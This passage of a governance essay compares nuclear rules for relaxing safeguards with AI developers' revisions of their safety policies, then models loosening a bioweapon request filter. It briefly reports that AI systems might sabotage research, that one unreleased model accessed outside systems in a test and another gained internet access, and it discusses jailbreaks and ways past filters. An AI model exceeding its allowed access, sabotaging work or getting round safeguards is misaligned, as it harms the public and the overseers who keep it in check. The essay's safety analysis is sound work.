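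Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued for embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators might learn of a relaxed safeguard before the public does.

### Insiders and the 2025 security standard

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it would apply to its next level of models. The standard had already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote.

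Anthropic gave two reasons. For biological and chemical weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of tricking the model past its safeguards) than through theft, and few employees could steal a model anyway. For automated AI research, the danger was that the AI system would sabotage the company's work, which could happen without anyone stealing the model.

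The reasoning is specific and fits the threats Anthropic had in mind, but the published evidence is a single paragraph. Anthropic did not estimate how many employees could take a model or how much harm one theft could do. The argument also depends on the list of threats being complete. An insider who gave a model to a hostile government would create a danger that does not depend on many people using it.

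Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Outsiders therefore had almost no time to question the narrower standard before the company relied on it, though the timing does not show that the change was wrong. Under the nuclear guide, a licensee would have had to justify the exclusion to the NRC first.

### Anthropic's commitment not to train without safeguards

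The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, was a much larger change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept risk acceptable. Version 3.0 split this commitment into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

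Anthropic justified this by arguing that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen."

The argument is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain why the old exception for careless competitors wasn't enough. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and used the exception if a rival moved ahead without safeguards. In Anthropic's defense, a promise that a company expects to break has little value, and in the new policy it is more candid about what it will do on its own.

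The rewrite also added obligations. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and it archives the goals it has completed or significantly modified. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method that finds ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, who are paid to look for them.

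In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. So the company can still delay development without the old commitment, but outsiders can no longer cite a promise that requires it to.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to halt development of a model with Critical cybersecurity capability until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI found that a model called Astra might reach that level of capability.

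OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tightened restrictions on its research systems after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

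On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also described the stronger safeguards it was preparing for release. It has since made Astra available to the public.

Whether this was a relaxation depends on what it is compared with. Astra has stronger safeguards than earlier models, and the 2025 rule allowed development to resume once OpenAI had specified a suitable standard. But OpenAI wrote that standard when it already had a model waiting for one, and then judged for itself whether the model met it. The public also gained access to a model with capabilities that had previously been grounds for stopping development.

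OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The failure did not involve the public version of Astra, so it is weak evidence about the decision to release. But it shows that OpenAI's containment was still unreliable weeks after the company had tightened it.

### How revisions add up

The NRC has revised its guide three times in 28 years. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three. Its changelog makes it possible to follow the requirements it dropped or loosened:

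| Date | Earlier requirement | Replacement | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Test models at least every three months | Up to six months | Short intervals led to rushed tests |
| October 2024 | Leave a sixfold buffer, in computing power, before a danger threshold | Informal estimates | Nobody could predict the right buffer with confidence |
| March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level in advance | Reconsider every threshold when safeguards are upgraded | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
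| May 2025 | Protect models against most insiders | Exclude sophisticated and state-compromised insiders | They add little to the main threats |
| February 2026 | Don't train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Company plans and industry recommendations | One company can't control the industry's risk |
| July 2026 | Show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance | Show them to at least 200 employees | The company is growing, and some details are very sensitive |

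Both October 2024 changes followed lapses that Anthropic itself reported. It had finished one set of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that neither lapse mattered much to safety, which may be true. But a nuclear licensee that missed a requirement could not resolve the lapse by removing the requirement.

The table leaves out revisions that tightened the policy. In April 2026, for example, the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The table therefore does not show that the policy has become weaker overall. Someone would have to weigh all the revisions together to find out, and the company's regular reports are not designed for that. The section on policy changes in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers only those made since the previous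 report.

Each Risk Report includes an assessment of overall risk, which serves a similar purpose to the nuclear guide's limit on total core damage frequency (CDF). But Anthropic makes this assessment by judgment, and a gradual increase in risk is hard to see without a number to compare with the previous one.

### The nuclear guide and AI practice compared

| | Regulatory Guide 1.174 | AI safeguards in December 2026 |
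|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The plant's licensing basis, which stays in force until the change is authorized | The developer's own policy and current safeguards, both of which it can revise |
| Burden of proof | On the licensee, before the change | On the developer, which mostly has to convince itself; some laws require published reasons |
| Approver | The NRC, except for minor changes and approved programs | Company executives, and sometimes the board |
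| Risk limit | Normally a ΔCDF of 10⁻⁵ and a ΔLERF of 10⁻⁶ per year | Verbal standards, such as no significant increase in risk |
| Accumulated changes | An updated PRA and a list of recent changes, usually with no cumulative limit | Changelogs and periodic reports, with no cumulative limit |
| Monitoring | A plan for each change, with results available to NRC inspectors | General monitoring by the developer, with some outside review but no required plan for each relaxation |

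## Applying the five principles to an AI safeguard

Nobody seems to have published an application of Regulatory Guide 1.174 to AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them concern arms races or international agencies. A newer group covers domestic safety regulation, and some of these works present the NRC as a possible model for an AI regulator, but Hatz does not mention the guide.

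A hypothetical change can show how far the guide would work for an AI safeguard. A company's chatbot has a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. It also refuses many doctors, students and vaccine researchers, so the company wants to loosen it. In tests, the current filter misses 2% of harmful requests, and the looser one would miss 5%. A second filter checks the chatbot's answers before users see them and catches 80% of what the first one misses. If the two filters fail independently, the share of harmful requests that gets past both would rise from 0.4% to 1.0%.

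### Principle 1: compliance without a fixed baseline

The preparatory work transfers easily. Like a licensee, the company can list every promise, law and internal document that the change affects, and find out why its engineers chose the present setting. If they chose it before the company had a second filter, that filter might justify some loosening. But if they chose it because the second filter had done badly against determined users, loosening the setting would mean relying on a filter the engineers distrusted.

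The company can change any of its baselines by itself. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, also covers some disclosed ones. One company had said it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. It later revised its framework to allow release if its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and announced the revision in its change log.

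Principle 1 would have force only if an outside body held a dated record of the safeguards and the company needed that body's agreement to weaken them. The record would have to cover more than the filter. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a "risk budget" for each component of an AI system, treats risk as depending on the data, computing resources and conditions of use as well as the model. A filter that misses 1% of harmful requests is less worrying if only hospital staff can use the chatbot than if anyone can.

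The record would also have to apply to later models, because AI companies replace their models within months, whereas a reactor runs for decades. Suppose the company's next model makes each successful request three times as likely to lead to severe harm. The risk then triples even if the filters stay the same. If the company also loosens the first filter, the risk rises by a factor of 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. The record should therefore state how much protection a model of a given ability needs, and the company should have to retest the filters with each new model.

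Without such a record, the company will probably compare each change with whatever came just before it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. They warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk grows unnoticed because every step looks small. For example, if a company raises its miss rate ten times, each time by 10% of the previous rate, the final rate is 2.6 times the original.

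Some researchers think the right comparison is with what is already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download, holds that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make overall risk grow exponentially. The two positions are compatible, since each release can add little risk while the total keeps growing. But a company that wants to loosen a filter has an obvious reason to prefer the comparison with what is already available.

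### Principle 2: filters that fail together

Defense in depth transfers better than the other principles. The company can describe its layers, such as checks on who may open an account, the model's training to refuse, the two filters, and the suspension of suspicious accounts. It can then ask whether the change would significantly weaken any of them. The guide's questions about redundancy, diversity and common causes also apply.

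The most important question is whether the second filter would still catch 80% of the misses. The company measured that figure on requests that get past the present filter. The looser filter would let through different ones, and the second filter might be worse at catching them, especially if the same team trained both filters on similar examples:

| How the second filter performs | Gets past both now | Gets past both after the change |
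|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of old and new misses | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Catches 80% of old misses but 20% of new ones | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Catches nothing, because it shares the first filter's weakness | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Catches 80% now, but nothing once attackers find a shared weakness | 0.4% | 5.0% |

The company could find out which of the first three rows is right by testing both filters together. It can't rule out the last row that way, because its testers may not have found the weakness yet.

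An AI company runs many copies of the same model behind the same filters, so a way past the filters that works on one copy works on all of them until the company fixes it. Nuclear plants mostly don't have this problem. A bad batch of fuel can stop both diesels at one plant, but the plant next door has its own fuel. Suppose people make 50 serious attempts a year to misuse the model, and there is a 10% chance each year that somebody publishes a way past both filters. If the fix takes a month, about four attempts fall within that month, and all succeed. On average this adds 0.4 successes a year, almost as many as the 0.5 expected from a 1% miss rate. Tests of the ordinary miss rate would not reveal this risk, or show whether the looser filter had increased it.

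In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) suggest a remedy familiar from nuclear plants, which is to combine several different filters and design the software to go into a safe state, such as handing over to a person, when something looks wrong. The company could buy its second filter from another developer that trained it on different examples. Under the guide's second consideration, though, a reviewer would give less credit to the person than to the filter, because tired staff with a long queue will approve things they should not.

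The AI company has nothing like a containment building, because it can't take back a harmful answer once a user has it. Suppliers, police and public health agencies may still prevent or limit the harm, but the company doesn't control them and can't guarantee that they will succeed.

It is also hard to make firm guarantees about the remaining layers. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five fields combine probabilities with fixed requirements for the worst events, and the researchers want AI companies to do the same. They concede that this is difficult with current models, whose workings developers cannot fully explain, and call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved. Until that research succeeds, a regulator could require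 a company to keep two filters of different designs, but could not require it to guarantee that no harmful request gets through.

### Principle 3: a margin without a physical limit

A safety margin needs a measurement and a limit. One possible measurement is the time that skilled testers need to get past the safeguards. Suppose the company sets a minimum of 40 hours. Its testers now need about 100 hours, and with the looser filter they would need 60, which is above the minimum. Real attackers may be more skilled than the testers, or learn from each other. If the company subtracts 25 hours to allow for this, the result is 35 hours, and the change fails.

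The safety margin for an AI safeguard is calculated the same way as the margin for a reactor's fuel temperature. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should already leave a margin for errors in their tests, improvements in the model after testing, and people getting around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' own frameworks often omit this margin.

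The 40-hour limit is the weak part because it depends on how much effort would discourage someone who wants to cause harm, and nobody has good data on that. The 2,200 °F limit for fuel cladding, by contrast, reflects a chemical reaction that anyone can study in a laboratory. Misuse filters also have no established engineering codes, so the company can't pass the first half of the guide's test by complying with one.

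### Principle 4: an estimate that varies by a factor of a million

To estimate the added risk, the company needs two more numbers: how many serious attempts people make each year, and how likely a success is to end in severe harm. Suppose there are 50 attempts and the chance of severe harm is 1 in 10,000. The added risk is then

50 × 0.006 × 10⁻⁴ = 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year,

or one severe event in about 33,000 years.

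The company can measure the 0.006, at least roughly. The other two numbers are guesses, and different guesses change the answer enormously:

| Attempts per year | Harm once in 1,000,000 successes | Harm once in 10,000 successes | Harm once in 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| 500 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻² |

The highest result is a million times the lowest, while the nuclear guide's Region II covers only a factor of ten. Under the nuclear limits on ΔCDF, two of these nine results would be in Region III, two in Region II and five in Region I. The company could also pick the region it wanted by changing an assumption. If it assumed 15 attempts instead of 50, the result would be 9 × 10⁻⁶, just inside Region II, and nobody could prove that assumption wrong.

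A regulator could not copy the limits unchanged, because they apply to core damage, which may hurt nobody outside the plant, while every event in this table is severe by definition.

### Attackers respond to the change

The calculation also assumes that people behave the same way after the change. Power failures do not become more frequent because a diesel generator is under repair, but attackers may move to whichever chatbot has the weakest filter. If loosening the filter doubled the number of attempts, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.2 to 1.0 a year rather than to 0.5, and the added risk would be 8 × 10⁻⁵.

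An attacker can also try more than once. Suppose an attacker makes 100 tries, each with an independent chance of getting past both filters. The chance that at least one works is 33% with the present filter and 63% with the looser one. The increase is then 30 percentage points instead of 0.6, and the added yearly risk is 1.5 × 10⁻³. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the company would suspend many accounts long before the hundredth try, and one useful answer may not help an attacker much. But it shows that the share of requests a filter misses is a poor measure of how many attackers it stops.

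*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a better measure. In its invented case, a developer pays a team of testers to get past its safeguards and records how long each harmful request takes them. Experts estimate how much time people with little training would be willing to spend on an attempt, and how their chance of success grows with that time. The developer then works out how much the extra effort reduces the yearly harm, and compares the remaining harm with what it would expect if it had never released the model.

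This replaces a percentage with something closer to what deters attackers, but the developer still needs experts to estimate the number of attempts per year and the harm per success. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes, among other things, that the number of attempts is fixed and that each attempt is independent. They acknowledge that some of the assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative.

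### There is no AI equivalent of core damage frequency

Nuclear analysts can add up the risks from causes as different as fires and pipe breaks because they all lead to the same event, core damage.

AI has no such event, because a biological attack, a large theft of money and a model that escapes its developer's control have little in common before the harm occurs. Ziosi and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to combine such different risks, or whether a single unacceptable one should make the whole model unacceptable. A company could count the harmful requests that get past every filter, which would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 a year in the example. But it would often not know that a request had got through, and the consequences would range from nothing to a disaster.

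Even a good estimate of the total risk from one company's models would leave out the risk from other companies' models. A person living near a reactor is exposed mainly to that reactor, but a person anywhere can be harmed by someone using any company's model.

Most companies have not said what total risk they would accept either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance and called its references to "appropriate" and "acceptable" risk vague and discretionary. It recommends that companies state the maximum risk they will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm.

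### Attempts to produce better numbers

Researchers disagree about whether AI risk can be estimated well enough to be useful.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues argue that probabilistic risk assessment can be applied to AI if nobody expects too much precision. Nuclear analysts combine the failure rates of pumps and valves, but an AI model doesn't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates, and it can fail in new ways. Under their method, assessors therefore start with what the model can do and trace how that could lead to harm in society. They choose a broad band for the likelihood and severity of each outcome, typically a factor of ten wide, and write down their evidence and assumptions.

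In the filter example, an assessor could estimate 10 to 100 attempts and a chance of harm between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. The added risk would then be between 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 6 × 10⁻⁴. That range spans a factor of 1,000, which is much narrower than a factor of a million, but it still runs from Region III far into Region I. The documented assumptions may be more useful than the result, because they would show a reviewer that the result depended on two guesses.

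Another group starts with the risk that would exist without AI and then estimates how much AI adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI. Language models also produced estimates, which one expert checked for implausible values.

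Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) make this kind of estimate in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. As in the filter example, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They estimate that public access to the most advanced models could add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. They compare this with a reference level of $1 billion, which they take from California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

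The $68 billion is very uncertain. It scales with an estimate of all cybercrime damage, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and it doesn't subtract the damage that AI prevents by helping defenders. But even at the bottom of that range, the result is about $14 billion, which is above the reference level. For access limited to vetted users, the result is much closer to $1 billion, and whether it exceeds the reference level depends on the assumptions. A rough estimate can therefore settle a case that is far from the reference level, but a request to loosen a safeguard slightly will usually be close to it.

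Anterola and colleagues could not set a limit for biological attacks. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how many people try, how often they succeed or how much harm results. Experts can give judgments, but there are no outcomes to check them against.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several hypothetical levels of ability. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* used a simple model with different assumptions about what AI could do. In that model, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a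 year.

These figures allow a second estimate for the filter. Suppose the specialists' whole increase of 1.2 percentage points would come through this company's chatbot if it had no filters, and that letting through an extra 0.6% of requests causes 0.6% of that increase. The added risk is then 0.012 × 0.006 = 7 × 10⁻⁵ per year, close to the 3 × 10⁻⁵ calculated above. This is weak confirmation, because the earlier figure used invented inputs, the new one rests on forecasts that nobody can test, and both treat harm as proportional to the share of requests that gets through.

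Gutfraind and Bier draw the opposite conclusion from the lack of data. They consider probabilistic assessment impractical for new and complex AI systems, particularly against attackers who adapt. They offer more than 100 strategies that need no probabilities, such as layered defenses, early warning, staged release and fallback plans. In an earlier project to reduce a chatbot's false statements, reviewers judged 15% of these strategies highly promising and new to the project. That project did not involve attackers, so it is weak evidence of how well the strategies would work against misuse.

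The disagreement is partly about timing. Gutfraind and Bier expect companies to move toward probabilities as data accumulate, and Touzet and colleagues want both approaches at once. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also takes a middle position. According to Anterola and colleagues, it recommends using expected harm to decide which model abilities should trigger stronger safeguards, instead of basing each release decision directly on a risk estimate. That makes sense for setting general rules, where experts can spend months on the estimate. It helps less with a request to loosen one filter by a few percentage points, because the model's abilities haven't changed.

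### Principle 5: easy to test, hard to observe

In some ways an AI company can monitor a change better than a nuclear licensee can. A plant that tests each of its two diesels monthly gets 24 results a year. The AI company could run 10,000 test requests overnight and would expect about 40 to get past both filters before the change and 100 after it. It could loosen the filter for 5% of users first and restore the old setting within minutes if something went wrong.

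But those tests only cover requests that somebody thought to include. The company also needs to know what real attackers do, and it mostly sees the attempts it stops. Of 50 attempts a year, the filters would stop an average of 49.8 now and 49.5 after the change, so the company would not notice the difference. If the number of blocked requests did fall, either fewer people could be trying or more could be succeeding.

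The model may not be in use long enough to provide better evidence. If the company replaces it after six months, the expected number of successful attempts in that time is 0.1 with the present filter and 0.25 with the looser one. The most likely number is zero in both cases, and any serious harm might come long after the model has been replaced.

Monitoring would therefore have to rely on testers who keep attacking the real system. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that continues this testing for as long as the model is available and fixes any serious weakness within a month. In one simulation, the safeguards suddenly stopped working, but a month was fast enough because each attempt was slow and the risk took three months to reach the limit. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow if someone could use the weakness to cause great harm within days.

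### The case for such a rule

The best argument for an AI version of the guide is that it would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to loosen a safeguard. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes placing the burden on developers of high-risk AI more generally, who would have to show that they keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator.

The burden of proof matters more for loosening a safeguard than for most decisions because the pressure is one-sided. The company hears from researchers whose requests its filter wrongly refuses, and it can count the customers it loses, but it never hears from the people the filter protected. Without a rule assigning the burden, anyone who thinks the filter is still necessary has to prove that a rare disaster would otherwise happen, which is nearly impossible.

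Critics can reply that if a strict filter delays work on a vaccine, people may die, and they are as hard to identify as the people the filter protects. This is a good reason to include the benefits of loosening the filter in the request, as the nuclear guide does, but it does not justify making the change before finding out how much protection would be lost.

A more serious objection is that companies may add fewer safeguards if they know they will need permission to remove them. A company that is unsure whether a new filter will refuse too many people might not try it. Nuclear licensees have a similar reason to make improvements without turning them into license conditions. A regulator could reduce the problem by letting companies register a new safeguard as a trial and withdraw it freely during the first three months.

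### The case against it

One objection is false precision. An estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ looks like a scientific result, and a busy official may not notice that its author chose the number of attempts. Ziosi and colleagues also argue that numerical risk scores in general can hide uncertainty. Supporters can answer that a vague phrase such as "no significant increase in risk" hides even more, since it contains no assumption that a critic could challenge. That is true if the author of the calculation shows the whole range. But under a rule with numerical limits, the company benefits from finding one number below the limit, and in this example it could easily do so.

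A second objection is that a new AI regulator would have few incidents to study and would depend on the companies for most of its information. When the NRC issued its guide in 1998, it had its own analysts, more than two decades of experience with risk models, and thousands of reports on equipment failures.

Nuclear regulators began with fixed requirements and added risk estimates later, so the lack of data on AI is an argument for starting the same way, not for having no rule. It does count against copying a guide that assumes those requirements already exist. Starting with fixed requirements is a better reply to the lack of data than the usual one, which is that a regulator could require companies to report incidents and test results. Collecting data that way would take years, and it would not help much with biological attacks, which everyone hopes will stay too rare to study.

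Third, companies could satisfy the rule on paper and learn nothing. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research showing that formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident allowed people to overlook safety problems they found uncomfortable. An AI company could likewise produce a long report that discusses every principle and concludes that each is met. *Safety Cases* (2024) suggests a partial remedy, in which outside experts would write a "risk case" against the company's case and the regulator would read both before deciding. This only works if the experts have enough access to find real weaknesses.

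The rule could also slow repairs. Companies update their filters often, sometimes daily, and a single update can make a filter stricter on some requests and looser on others. If every update needed a review, attackers would have more time to exploit known weaknesses. The regulator could exempt updates that pass an automatic test, much as nuclear licensees can make minor changes on their own, and review only those that weaken overall protection.

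### A version without an absolute risk number

The two guesses that ruin the risk estimate don't matter if the company only compares the protection before and after the change. Raising the share of attempts that get through from 0.4% to 1.0% multiplies the risk by 2.5, whether there are 5 attempts a year or 500, and whatever the chance of harm per success.

European transport regulators already use a rule of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as a requirement that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Anthropic's promise about its chemical and biological weapons protections, described earlier, is similar but has no outside judge. A version for AI safeguards could work like this:

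1. Before releasing a model, the company gives an outside body a record of its safeguards, the reason for each one and how well they perform together. The company can't lower this baseline by itself, and approved changes don't reset it.
2. To loosen a safeguard, the company shows that the whole system would still protect at least as well as the baseline. Independent testers attack both versions for the same length of time, using requests the company has not seen.
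3. Some requirements apply whatever the tests show. For example, the company must keep at least two filters of different designs and be able to restore the old setting within an hour.
4. A second outside team argues against the change, and someone who doesn't answer for the product's sales makes the decision. The company publishes the reasons, leaving out details that would help attackers.
5. The company introduces the change to a small group first, while the testers continue. If they find a general way past the safeguards, the old setting returns until the company has fixed the problem.
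6. If a new model is significantly more capable, the company has to meet a stricter baseline.

The company's original request would fail the second step, because it would raise the share of harmful requests that get through from 0.4% to 1.0%. The company could then redesign the change, as nuclear licensees often do. Suppose most of the people wrongly refused are biologists whose employers can confirm their identity, and only 2% of harmful attempts come from such accounts. The company could loosen the filter for these biologists and improve the second filter for everyone else, so that it catches 81% of misses instead of 80%. The share of harmful requests that get through would then be 0.98 × 0.38% + 0.02 × 1.0% = 0.39%, slightly below today's 0.4%, and most of the legitimate users would get what they wanted.

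Attackers would then have a reason to steal or fake those accounts. If 20% of attempts came through them, the share would rise to 0.50%, and the change would fail. Under Principle 5, the company would have to watch for this after approval, which is more useful than waiting for a disaster. The comparison would also be invalid if the change attracted more attackers, because the number of attempts would no longer cancel out. Testers could not reliably distinguish 0.39% from 0.40%, so the outside body would have to decide in advance how large a difference to ignore. It should measure that difference from the original baseline, or small losses could add up again.

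This version is stricter than the nuclear guide in that it allows no deliberate increase in risk, but weaker in that it can't show whether the baseline was safe enough. A company that released its model with poor filters would only have to keep them from getting worse. The first release would need its own test, and nobody yet knows how to set one in absolute terms for biological misuse.
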